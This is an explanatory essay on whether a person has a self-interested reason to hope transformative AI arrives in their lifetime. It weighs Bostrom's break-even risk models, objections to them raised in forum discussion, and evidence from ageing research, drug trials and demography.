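# Is It in Your Self-Interest to Hope That Transformative AI Arrives in Your Lifetime?

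## What is being hoped for, and what counts as self-interest

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Some people expect it to cure ageing and conclude that anyone who wants to go on living should hope it arrives before they die.

*The Personal Implications of AGI Realism* is an essay by someone born in 2004 who has this kind of hope. The author thinks AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work) will more likely than not arrive in their lifetime. Their picture of a good outcome comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who thinks AI might double the human lifespan and cure nearly every disease. The author wants to be there whether it goes well or badly, "even if it's the cause of my demise". The essay recommends driving carefully, staying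 out of strong sun, and looking both ways before crossing the street, to avoid dying a few years before superintelligence arrives.

Superintelligence is the stronger of the two terms. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) defines it as "general artificial intelligence greatly outstripping the cognitive capacities of humans". For someone hoping to live longer, the exact threshold matters less than whether the system can do medical research far better than people.

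### Forecasting, hoping, judging, hastening

People who talk about living to see AI tend to conflate four attitudes: forecasting that AI will come, hoping that it will, judging that its arrival would be good for them, and acting to hasten it. The essay's author forecasts AI's arrival and hopes for it, but does nothing to hasten it. It is less clear whether they also judge that AGI would be good for them, since someone who wants to watch even a fatal event must value something besides extra years.

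Other people combine the attitudes differently. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares forecast that superintelligence would almost certainly be a catastrophe, and they want a global ban. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) describes an old person who judges that getting superintelligence very soon is in their own narrow interest, but who hopes it comes later for the sake of grandchildren with decades ahead of them. Bostrom also notes that some people may push AI forward for glory, profit or influence, which need not have anything to do with living longer.

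Hoping for transformative AI is morally different from working to make it arrive sooner. A private hope endangers nobody, but the work may change the risks for everyone alive, so it needs a justification that the hope does not.

The hope that AI arrives in one's lifetime can come true because AI comes earlier or because the person dies later. Very few people can noticeably change when AI arrives, but most can do something to delay their own death. The essay's advice about roads and sunlight therefore suits anyone who has the hope, including someone who would like AI development to slow down.

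### "In my lifetime" and "soon"

A cure for ageing would lengthen a person's lifetime, so "in my lifetime" needs a definition. Here, "lifetime" means the life the person would have had without transformative AI. The AI could arrive before that life would have ended, afterwards, or never.

A narrow account of self-interest counts only what happens to a person while they are alive. On this account, AI that arrives after a person's death is no better for them than AI that never arrives. (People who sign up for cryonics, the preservation of the body at very low temperature in the hope of later revival, are betting that they will be an exception.) AI that arrives during their lifetime offers some chance of a much longer life and some chance of an early death, and the question is whether that gamble is better than living out the years they would otherwise have had and dying an ordinary death.

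The mortality hazard is the chance that someone alive at the start of a year will die during it. Life expectancy is the average number of years that people in a given situation have left. If the hazard never changed, life expectancy would be roughly one divided by the hazard, so at 2.5 per cent a year people would live another 40 years on average. In reality, the hazard rises steeply with age. A cure for ageing would stop that rise. If everyone kept the hazard of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, Bostrom calculates that life expectancy would be about 1,400 years.

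A longer life may not be a better one, because that depends on the world in which the extra years are spent. Lock-in means that a state of the world, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes nearly impossible to change. Someone who dies at 80 can suffer under a bad regime for 80 years at most, but someone who lives for centuries under a locked-in regime has no such limit and no prospect of outliving it.

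A different question is whether sooner or later is better for a person if AI will arrive within their lifetime either way. Both dates offer the cure, so the comparison is no longer between the cure and ordinary death. The answer depends on the danger at each date, the chance of dying during the wait, and how good the years before and after AI arrives would be.

Take a woman of 25 and two possible dates for AI, one when she is 30 and one when she is 60. The odds here are invented: early arrival kills everyone with a probability of 20 per cent and late arrival with a probability of 5 per cent, she is nearly certain to reach 30, and she has a nine in ten chance of reaching 60. Early arrival gives her about an 80 per cent chance of getting through to the other side. Late arrival gives her 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent, and three decades of ordinary adult life before she faces the danger at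 all. If a successful AI would give her centuries, even the early date beats no AI. The late date beats both. For her own sake, then, she should hope that AI comes in her lifetime and also hope that it does not come soon. (Somebody who found present life miserable, or who cared much more about the next few years than about later ones, might reasonably come out elsewhere.)

Even if you would benefit from transformative AI arriving in your lifetime rather than after it, you would therefore not necessarily benefit from it arriving sooner. Bostrom and colleagues give an extreme example in a footnote. They suggest that people who put very little value on distant years of life might want superintelligence postponed "until they are at death's door", because its arrival could bring a period of higher risk. Such people would still want it to arrive before they die, but as late as possible.

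Bostrom's 2026 paper also separates the comparisons. It starts with a model in which the world launches superintelligence immediately or never, then moves to models in which the world chooses a date. The never-or-now model fits the individual's first comparison fairly well, since "never" and "after I am dead" are equivalent for someone with narrow interests. But it is a poor guide to whether to hurry, because a person can prefer a very high risk to never having AI and still refuse the same risk if waiting ten years would halve it.

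### What makes a life go better

Self-interest here means what makes a person's own life go better for that person, which philosophers also call prudential value. It differs from what the person wants or chooses, since the grandparent in Bostrom's example may choose a delay that leads to their own death. Philosophers usually sort theories of what makes a life go better into three families.

According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. "Pleasure" includes quiet contentment and absorption in work as well as thrills. On this theory, a longer life is better if the added years feel good on balance, and nothing that happens after death can affect how well a life went, because the dead feel nothing.

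Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Someone who badly wants to see the 23rd century therefore gains a great deal from a cure for ageing, while someone who wants only to finish a book and see a daughter settled may gain much less. Some versions also count desires that are fulfilled after the person dies or without their knowledge. On those versions, AI that arrives after someone's death could still make their life go better if they had wanted humanity to flourish, whereas on the narrow account they would gain nothing from it.

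Objective-list theories hold that certain things, typically including knowledge, friendship, achievement and freedom, are good for a person whether or not that person enjoys or wants them. A longer life gives a person more opportunity for all of these, though AI might also make some of them harder to attain. If machines make all the discoveries, for example, there may be less left for people to achieve.

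The choice of theory has already caused a dispute about the 2026 paper. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, objects that most of its analysis concerns hedonic well-being and leaves out people's preferences. Jan Kulveit makes a similar complaint in the discussion under the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He says that a count of good-quality years captures none of what ordinary people want for their children's happiness, for the world's survival, or for their own ability to understand the world they live in. Bostrom replied that people do have such preferences. His paper considers concern for relatives and friends, and he argues that it may roughly cancel out, because grandparents and grandchildren love each other. He left the wish for the world to go on for a separate analysis.

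### Whose good is at stake

Self-interest concerns one person. Two moral views concern many, and both are easy to confuse with it.

The person-affecting view counts the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway, and gives no weight to creating new people. Bostrom uses a narrower form limited to people alive now. The impartial view gives equal weight to everyone's interests, including those of people who may exist in the future. Bostrom calls this kind of view the impersonal perspective.

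One example separates all three. A woman of 90, who will certainly die within a few years, can choose when the world launches a superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, it cures ageing for everyone then alive. If it fails, everyone dies. Waiting makes the launch safer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 85 of every 100 people alive today will still be alive in 20 years, and almost none in a century.

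| Launch | Risk that everyone dies | Her chance of living to benefit | Expected share of people alive today who benefit | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 30% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| In 20 years | 5% | 0% | 81% | 95% |
| In 100 years | 1% | 0% | about 0% | 99% |

Her self-interest favours launching now, since no later date offers her anything beyond her last few years. The person-affecting view, in Bostrom's narrower form, favours waiting 20 years, because about 81 per cent of the people alive today would then benefit (0.85 × 0.95), against 70 per cent if the launch were now. The impartial view can favour waiting the full century. Nearly everyone now alive would then miss out on a long life, but safety would rise by four percentage points for everybody who might come later. If future lives are as good as the ones given up, the gain outweighs the loss once the future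 would hold more than about twenty times as many people as are alive today (0.81 divided by 0.04).

The person-affecting view differs from selfishness, since in this case it requires the woman to give up her only chance for the sake of strangers. Oliver Habryka, another participant in the *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* discussion, nonetheless compared it to the standpoint of somebody who does not want to die and does not care whom they kill to avoid it. A third participant answered that many people hold person-affecting views as their best account of altruism, because they doubt that creating happy new people helps anyone while existing people suffer. Habryka's worry has some basis, because the narrow version gives little reason to object to human extinction if everyone alive first gets a full and happy life. But that objection is about how the view treats future people, and concern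 for eight billion others is still not self-interest.

The confusion is understandable because the calculations look similar for an average person. If everybody had the same number of years left and faced the same risks, whatever was best for one existing person would be best for all of them. But people differ in age and health, so the 90-year-old and the 25-year-old above want transformative AI to arrive at different times.

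### Where the idea comes from

Bostrom has written about the pace of AI development for more than twenty years, mostly from an impartial perspective. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, first published in 2003, weighed the pros and cons of speeding up or slowing down the development of superintelligence. *Astronomical Waste*, published the same year, argued that standard utilitarians, who want to maximize total well-being, should put the safety of technological development far ahead of its pace. It offered utilitarians with a person-affecting outlook only "a modified version" of that advice.

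His 2014 book *Superintelligence* compares the impersonal and person-affecting perspectives. On the impersonal one, it says of new people with lives worth living, "the more happy lives created, the better". On the person-affecting one, speed looks attractive. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on the relevant chapter, explains that people alive now are at risk of dying within the century, and advanced technology might save them. The notes add that once there is a reasonable chance of very long lives by some other route, people who hold the person-affecting view have much more to lose and should become wary again of trading safety for speed.

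Bostrom and colleagues (2016) included the personal stake among the aims of AI policy. They wrote that progress should come "soon enough" for existing people to enjoy some of it, and that for people who care a lot about their own or their family's survival, a path's appeal may depend on whether it is fast enough to save them. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, quantified the tradeoff between waiting and launching AGI. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and found it worrying that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even greater risks.

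Bostrom's 2026 paper develops the person-affecting case at length. He likens superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He has said that he would not endorse the person-affecting standpoint all things considered, but regards it as one possible component of a more plausible view. His calculations mostly treat the present population as a whole, starting from an average of 40 years left to live. He grants that the best date for superintelligence to arrive for a given person depends on their age, health and current quality of life.

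## The basic argument: comparing life expectancies

The case for hoping that transformative AI arrives in your lifetime rests on two numbers: how long you can expect to live without it, and how long you can expect to live with it. Written out as premises, it goes like this:

1. Without transformative AI, you will die within some number of decades, of ageing if nothing else gets you first.
2. If transformative AI arrives in your lifetime and does not kill you, it will lead to a cure for ageing in time for you to use it, and you will live far longer.
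3. The extra years will be about as good for you as the years you have now, or better.
4. One prospect is better for you than another if it offers more years of life on average, counting good years for more than bad ones.
5. The chance that AI kills you is low enough that you still gain years on average.
6. So it is better for you if transformative AI arrives in your lifetime than if it does not.

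In response to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom argues that one could equally say that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone dies. He puts the current toll at 170,000 deaths a day. The two outcomes are very different, because without superintelligence people die one at a time and leave a living world behind, but that difference is irrelevant on the narrow account of self-interest.

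The surprise is in the premise about risk, because "low enough" turns out to be very high.

### The go/no-go model

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, he estimates that the average person has 40 years left. He subtracts the median age of the world's population (a little over 30) from global life expectancy at birth (about 73) and rounds. This is rough, since people who have already reached 30 can expect to live past 73, but a few years' difference barely affects the comparison. With superintelligence, he estimates that the average person has about 1,400 years left, assuming the risk of dying stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old.

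Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. A launch then offers zero years with probability *x* and 1,400 years with probability 1 − *x*, for an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400. That beats 40 years whenever

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

This is the break-even risk, the probability of being killed by AI at which its arrival neither raises nor lowers your expected value. If the risk is exactly 97 per cent, you have a 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years and otherwise die immediately. That is an average of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 you would have without the launch. Someone who is averse to risk, or who cares less about distant years, would want much better odds.

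The general version replaces the numbers with letters. Let *m*₀ be the mortality hazard before AI and *m*₁ the hazard after a successful launch. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality weights, which measure how good a year of life is before and after. With a constant hazard, people live 1/*m* years on average, so a life is worth *q*/*m* once each year counts for its quality. Launching is better when (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ is greater than *q*₀/*m*₀, which rearranges to

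*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

Bostrom works this out for a successful AI that gives people 1,400 years, and for one that gives them only 60, perhaps because medicine improves but ageing itself goes uncured. These are the break-even risks:

| Life expectancy after AI | Life after AI is equally good | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
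| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Quality hardly affects the break-even risk in the top row, because the extra centuries already make it high, but accounts for most of it in the bottom row. If AI made life twice as good but no longer, the formula would still give a break-even risk of 50 per cent. Few people would accept an even chance of immediate death in exchange for that improvement. This is some reason to doubt that average quality-weighted years capture what people value in their lives, or at least that anyone can read the weights so literally.

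Bostrom calls the figure of 1,400 conservative, since a superintelligence might prevent accidents and infections as well as ageing. When a reader of the forum copy complained that he might as well have chosen a million, Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily". He wanted to illustrate that life expectancy goes up even at quite high levels of AI risk, because he had seen opponents of AI claim or insinuate the opposite.

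The exact number is not very important for that purpose. If a successful AI gave people 14,000 years, the break-even risk would be 99.7 per cent. At 400 years it would be 90 per cent, and at 200 years, 80 per cent. The break-even risk falls steeply only as the new lifespan approaches the old one.

It may be more useful to start with the risk and calculate how many years AI would have to add to offset it, since most people have some opinion about the risk but very little idea how long a cured person would live. Someone with 40 years left who faces a 10 per cent risk of being killed needs AI to add only about four and a half years to break even. At a 50 per cent risk they need another 40 years, and at 90 per cent another 360. The result at 10 per cent is much harder to dismiss than the startling 97 per cent figure. Even if you think Bostrom's picture of rejuvenation medicine is absurdly optimistic,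 you can still find that a fairly modest medical advance would make a one-in-ten risk of death worth taking, in years of life.

### One person's numbers

Nobody is the average human being, so a person using the model should replace the 40 with their own remaining years. Someone with 50 years left has a break-even risk of 1 − 50/1,400, and someone with 10 years left has one of 1 − 10/1,400. The last column shows what happens if AI adds just 20 years to whatever the person already had:

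| Years left without AI | Break-even risk if AI gives 1,400 years | Break-even risk if AI adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 96.4% | 28.6% |
| 40 | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 66.7% |

If the prize is 1,400 years, the young and the old get nearly the same answer, and for both of them almost any chance of survival is enough. If the prize is 20 years, age matters a great deal. A 70 per cent chance of surviving would be a bad deal for the person with 50 years left and an excellent one for the person with 10. (This assumes that both would get the treatment. Someone with 10 years left might well die before it reached them.)

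In the model, AI arrives tomorrow, but people who hope for it in their lifetime usually imagine a later date. You would have lived the years before it arrives anyway, so they cancel out of the comparison. You stake only the years you would otherwise have left on the day it arrives. That number is smaller the later AI arrives within your lifetime. Suppose a woman now has 40 years left, and AI arrives when she has 15. Her break-even risk on that day is 1 − 15/1,400, or 98.9 per cent.

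The model is better suited to evaluating the hope that transformative AI arrives "in my lifetime rather than never" than to evaluating policy, because the person hoping can't set the date or make the launch safer. Governments and AI companies can change the risk by slowing down, testing first, or building the system and delaying its release. Even Bostrom's more elaborate models treat timing as something the world can simply choose, and he says that they do not on their own support any particular policy.

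### A blunter version

More than two years before Bostrom's paper, *Saying the quiet part out loud* (2023) made much the same case with almost no arithmetic. The post appeared on LessWrong, a forum with a long-running interest in AI risk. It starts with its author's wish to balance caution and recklessness so that AGI arrives at the last moment that still saves the author and the people close to them.

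The author was puzzled that nobody seemed to discuss this view, since the forum's members talked so much about both immortality and AI risk. The few times the author raised it at meetups, people seemed suspicious or hostile. The author concedes that the view may be sociopathic and that it is incompatible with valuing future civilization very highly. But they think it is internally consistent and fits how most people behave, since most people care far more about themselves and their families than about strangers in the distant future. The author suggests that many people may secretly hold this view, and that motives neither side admits may drive some of the dispute between those who want to pause AI and those who want to speed it up.

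Most people alive today will either survive the arrival of AGI together or die together, so the author expects their political interests to coincide, except where they differ by age. The date AGI arrives also determines who misses out on its benefits, and the author sees no way to compensate them.

The post is franker about motive than Bostrom's paper, but in one respect more cautious. "The last possible moment" leaves time for safety work right up to a personal deadline, whereas the go/no-go model doesn't include the option of waiting. The post's author also wants to steer how fast AI develops, not just hope. One commenter doubted that speeding up AI would even serve the selfish goal. With AGI probably close, they argued, you would improve your own odds more by helping it go well than by making it come sooner.

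### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares building AI to risky surgery. Writers who think AI too dangerous often compare it to Russian roulette, which he says is misplaced. In his example, a patient with advanced heart disease can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing risk of dying on any given day. An operation is much more likely to kill the patient at once, but if it works, the patient gets many more years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on things like the patient's tolerance for risk and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available.

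The two analogies differ in how much a survivor gains. A healthy person who survives a round of Russian roulette has the same life expectancy as before, so the formula gives a break-even risk of zero. The heart patient could gain years, so some risk is worth taking. Which analogy fits AI depends on how much longer and better life would be after a successful launch. Someone who doubts that AI would do much for their lifespan has good reason to prefer the Russian roulette analogy.

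Bostrom's patient has months to live, while most people have decades. This difference matters less than one might expect, because the calculation depends on the ratio between a person's remaining life with the gain and without it. Going from 40 years to 1,400 multiplies remaining life by 35, as would an operation that gave a patient with four months left nearly 12 years. Most people would consider that operation even at quite a high risk. In the modest case, where 40 years become 60, the equivalent operation would give the patient six months instead of four.

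A more serious difference is that surgeons can estimate the risk from how many earlier patients died in the operation, but nobody has launched a superintelligence before. Any figure for *x* is therefore a matter of judgement, and people's judgements differ enormously.

The analogy fits worst on who takes the risk. A patient who agrees to surgery risks only their own life. One participant in the forum discussion objected that if transformative AI goes wrong, it also kills everyone else alive and prevents all future generations. Kulveit complained that the analysis hands the patient's decision to a utilitarian planner. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably gets the final say, and that one can still set out the tradeoffs to help them choose, whoever should decide. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the analogy still fits badly because AI puts some eight billion people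 at risk together, many of whom would refuse (Häggström, for one, insists on informed consent).

None of this changes your break-even risk in the narrow sense, which ignores other people's deaths. The surgery analogy is therefore more useful to someone asking what would be good for them than to someone deciding whether to operate.

### Killing 97 per cent to save 3

Another objection in the forum discussion starts from a footnote in which Bostrom writes that the danger could be treated as the expected fraction of humanity that dies, rather than the probability that everyone dies. The critic compares two deals. In the first, there is a 97 per cent chance that AI kills everyone and a 3 per cent chance that everyone gets 1,400 years. In the second, AI certainly kills 97 per cent of people and the remaining 3 per cent get 1,400 years. Average life expectancy is the same in both, so the go/no-go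 model rates them equally, yet nearly everyone would find the second deal horrific.

The critic also argues that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble with everyone's lives is worse than the certain massacre, because the gamble will probably leave nobody alive. Survivors of the massacre could have children and rebuild. The critic concludes that anyone who would accept the gamble should accept the massacre too.

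Bostrom answered that it would be highly misleading to read the model as showing that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. It shows only that, given its assumptions, launching the AI raises life expectancy at any risk up to that level. It ignores how the years are distributed among people and the possibility that each additional year is worth less than the last. He added that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the consequences were identical. The critic was not satisfied, and pointed out that in one of Bostrom's timing models, which has a starting risk of 50 per cent and slow progress on safety, the best time to launch comes while the risk is still 32 per cent.

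Bostrom is right about what the model proves. His distinction between killing and allowing progress seems weaker, because the people who launch a superintelligence are acting, and they would know the odds. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who concludes that we may launch one because it would raise our life expectancy.

It has much less force against the claim about self-interest. Both deals give you a 97 per cent chance of dying and a 3 per cent chance of a very long life, so from a narrowly selfish point of view you have little reason to prefer one to the other. One difference is that a survivor of the massacre would probably have lost almost everyone they knew, though the critic anticipates this and suggests sparing whole clusters of families and friends. That the two deals are so close in selfish terms is a good reason not to decide what the world should do on the basis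 of narrow self-interest.

### "Clear" or "plausible"?

In the published PDF of his paper, Bostrom writes that once we consider both the benefits and the dangers, it "becomes clear" that our individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. In the version published on the forum, he writes "becomes plausible" instead.

"Plausible" is the better word, because the arithmetic is clear but the conclusion also depends on numbers that nobody has established. Nor can a comparison between now and never support "reasonably soon". Both copies also say that the conclusion holds even on highly pessimistic assumptions about AI risk, but it fails if the risk is high enough. If the risk were 99 per cent, launching immediately would offer an average of 14 years instead of 40.

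How far the argument carries for a particular person depends on these inputs:

- How many years they would have without transformative AI. Ordinary medical progress could raise this number and make the gamble less attractive.
- Whether AI would lengthen this person's life, and in time. The model gives the benefit to everyone. One participant in the discussion asked what would happen if only 3,000 or so billionaires lived to 1,400. The world's average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours, and everybody else would be running the risk for nothing.
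- How likely AI is to kill them. Bostrom's figure is for human extinction. He notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, in which case the tolerable chance of misalignment would be higher still. But a person can also die in a disaster that humanity survives.
- How good life would be afterwards. The formula works only if both quality weights are positive. In a future worse than death, every added year would count against AI's arrival.
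- Whether a year in the distant future is worth as much to them as next year, and whether a small chance of many centuries is worth its mathematical average.
- Whether the alternative is no AI at all, or a safer AI that arrives later in their life.
- What they want besides years. A parent who would give up centuries to keep a child safe has interests that no count of their own remaining years can measure.

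## Whether AI would lengthen your life, and what else might

The go/no-go formula gives 1,400 years to everyone who survives the arrival of transformative AI. For a particular person to get anything like that, somebody has to find a treatment for ageing, show that it works in people, and deliver it while this person is still alive. Let *s* be the probability that all of this happens, assuming that AI arrives in the person's lifetime and does not kill them. If it does not happen, suppose they live out the 40 years they would have had anyway. Surviving the arrival of AI then gives them an average of 40 + 1,360*s* years, and the break-even risk becomes

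1 − 40/(40 + 1,360*s*).

| Chance that this person gets the long life (*s*) | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 100% | 97% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 10% | 77% |
| 3% | 50% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

A 50 per cent chance of a cure gives almost the same break-even risk of death as a certain cure. Below about 10 per cent, the break-even risk falls quickly, because at 3 per cent the average gain from the cure is only about as large as the 40 years at stake. At 1 per cent, breaking even means accepting a one-in-four risk of death for a one-in-a-hundred chance of living for centuries, which few people would do, whatever the average gain.

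So it matters a lot whether your own *s* is closer to 50 per cent or to 1 per cent.

### Discovery and laboratory work

Amodei makes the optimists' case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks at a time, and runs as millions of copies. It would do the whole job of a biologist, including choosing experiments and directing the people or robots who carry them out.

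Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. Many of these are tools, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. The same few researchers often make them, which suggests that talent matters more than luck, and they often come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei therefore guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times faster and fit the next 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10. He expects the results to include the end of most cancer, the prevention of Alzheimer's disease and a human lifespan of 150 years.

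Thinking faster doesn't make cells divide faster or mice age faster, though. Many experiments also depend on the results of earlier ones. Amodei accepts this, and is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in a year. These limits matter most in ageing research, because researchers most want to know how long the subject lives. Finding out takes a few years in mice and could take decades in people.

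The obvious way around this is to use a biomarker, a measurement of how far a body has aged. Amodei guesses that reliable biomarkers may be the most important thing missing, because they would let researchers see within months whether a treatment was working. AI could search for good ones in existing medical records and stored blood samples. But a drug might improve the measurement without slowing ageing, and the only sure way to find out is to wait and see whether people who take it live longer.

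Researchers can already extend the lives of some animals. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* (2025) reports that silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan, and Amodei cites drugs that raise the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent. But people may not benefit in proportion. Aubrey de Grey is far more optimistic about long lives than most ageing researchers, yet he argues in *Escape Velocity* (2004) that long-lived species gain proportionally less from a low-calorie diet or from drugs that imitate one. He expects the extra time people gain to be not much longer than what short-lived animals gain. A 50 per cent increase would give a rat that would otherwise live three years another 18 months.

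De Grey hopes to extend life by repairing the damage ageing causes instead of slowing ageing itself. One candidate is cellular reprogramming, which partly returns adult cells to a younger state and has extended the remaining lives of old animals. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* (2025), which a cancer cell biologist co-wrote, argues that the body is too closely integrated for anyone to hold off ageing this way without serious side effects. AI might solve that problem, but the difficulty lies in how bodies work, and nobody knows how much of it greater intelligence could overcome.

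### Trials, and where AI medicine stands in late 2026

Most drugs that enter human trials fail. According to US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), about 70 per cent of drugs pass Phase 1, which tests safety and dose. About 33 per cent of those pass Phase 2, which looks for signs that the drug works, and 25 to 30 per cent of those pass Phase 3, a much larger test. At these rates, about 6 per cent of drugs pass all three phases, which together take between about two and seven years.

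AI could raise the success rate by choosing better drug candidates, and it could run so many programmes at once that the failure of any one drug would matter less. Amodei adds that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. An average cancer drug extends survival by a few months, and detecting so small an effect takes a huge study. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months because the vaccines worked so well. He thinks a very effective drug could get through the process in about a year.

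How far this applies to ageing depends on the treatment. Suppose 80-year-olds normally have a 5 per cent chance of dying within a year, and a drug halves it. If a thousand of them take the drug and a thousand do not, about 25 people in the first group and 50 in the second will die within a year, so a trial would give a fairly clear result quickly. A drug that slows ageing in 30-year-olds is much harder to test, because hardly any 30-year-olds die in a given year with or without it. Young people might therefore have to wait longer for proof, though they also have more time to wait.

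AIAIAI.FYI reports that as of October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, and that some early candidates had failed. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment from the drug company Takeda. The FDA is reviewing it and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). People dispute whether it counts as an AI drug, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Isomorphic Labs, an AI drug-discovery company, has raised at least $7.7 billion but has not tested anything in people, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*.

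The candidate most relevant to ageing is rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine (2026), which developed it with AI, announced in September that the first patient in a Phase 3 trial had received a dose. Patients will take the drug for 52 weeks, and the trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. The company also claims that the drug lowered patients' biological age on six ageing clocks, biomarkers of the kind described above. This claim comes from the drug's own developer and concerns people with a lung disease, and it doesn't show that anyone will live longer.

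Evidence on other ageing treatments in humans is thin. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, noted that methods that lengthen animals' lives were not yet used against human ageing. In 2015, the FDA allowed a trial of the diabetes drug metformin as a treatment for ageing. An older column in Scientific American called the signs of metformin's anti-ageing effects promising, but warned readers not to expect radical life extension soon.

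These drugs are a poor test of Amodei's prediction, because they come from much narrower systems than the one he describes. They do show how long approval can take after a drug has been designed. Researchers have already identified rentosertib's target, designed the molecule and obtained early results in humans, but it is still years from approval.

### Approval, manufacture and access

AI can write an application for a drug's approval, but regulators still have to be convinced by the evidence. BioSpace reports that in late 2026 the FDA turned down the cancer drug ivonescimab because its trial had not shown that patients lived longer. If regulators required the same proof for a drug that healthy people take at 40 to prevent ageing, getting it would take decades. They might accept biomarkers instead, or some countries might be more permissive than others. In that case, a person's *s* would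 depend partly on where they live and how much risk they will tolerate.

How hard the treatment is to manufacture depends on what it turns out to be. A pill is easy to make in bulk, but a treatment like CAR-T, in which doctors remove a patient's immune cells, reprogram them and put them back, is much harder to give to billions of people. AI could plan the factories and perhaps run them, but somebody still has to build them.

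Amodei is fairly relaxed about this stage, because people generally do get medicines once they exist. But Bostrom thinks AI systems just short of AGI are unlikely to lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then more time to spread around the world. In his go/no-go model, though, everyone has the mortality hazard of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as superintelligence arrives. A superintelligence might greatly shorten the delay, but it would start with the same hospitals and trial rules.

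Existing medicine reaches people unequally. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, compared 450 regions of Western Europe. In the tenth of regions where men live longest, male life expectancy rose by 90 days a year in the 1990s and by 77 days a year in the 2010s. In the tenth where men die youngest, the gain fell from 129 days a year to 59 over the same period. If life expectancy can diverge like this between regions of rich neighbouring countries, a cure for ageing developed in California may not soon reach someone in a poor country.

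De Grey worried in 2004 that rationing rejuvenation treatments the way the world then rationed AIDS drugs would lead to violence. He hoped governments would pay for wide access with the money they saved on retirement benefits, since people who stay healthy can keep working. Those savings would give rich countries with ageing populations a selfish reason to treat their own citizens, but governments that pay for few pensions would have much less reason to do so.

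One way to estimate *s* is to multiply the probabilities of the steps it depends on. If you give even odds to each of four steps (AI finds a treatment in time, the treatment works in people, it reaches your country, and you can get it), *s* is about 6 per cent and the break-even risk is about 68 per cent. This method can easily make *s* too low, because the steps are not independent and there would be many attempts. An AI good enough to find a cure would probably also be good at testing and making it. Still, someone who finds each step quite plausible can expect far less than the 1,400 years assumed in the basic argument.

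### What the demographers' forecasts cover

Demographers have argued for decades about whether human life expectancy is approaching a limit. In 2024 S. Jay Olshansky, a professor of public health, and his colleagues published a study of the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, plus Hong Kong and the United States. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that gains in life expectancy slowed between 1990 and 2019 in almost all of these places. Even in Hong Kong, Olshansky and his colleagues expected only 12.8 per cent of girls and 4.4 per cent of boys born in 2019 to reach 100. They concluded that further radical life extension is implausible unless new technologies treat ageing itself.

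Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, studied life expectancy by year of birth in 23 rich countries. In the best-performing countries, each birth year from 1900 to 1938 lived on average 0.46 years longer than the one before. Had that continued, people born in 1980 would have lived to 100 on average. Using six forecasting methods, they found gains of only 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year for people born between 1939 and 2000, and no birth year in that range is forecast to reach an average of 100. More than half of the slowdown comes from smaller declines in deaths before the age of five, because so few young children now die in these countries that saving more of them can hardly raise the average.

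Other demographers are less gloomy. Bonnet and colleagues see the steady gains in the best regions as evidence that longer lives remain possible. But the two sides disagree over months of life expectancy per decade, and neither side's figures are close to a lifespan of 150.

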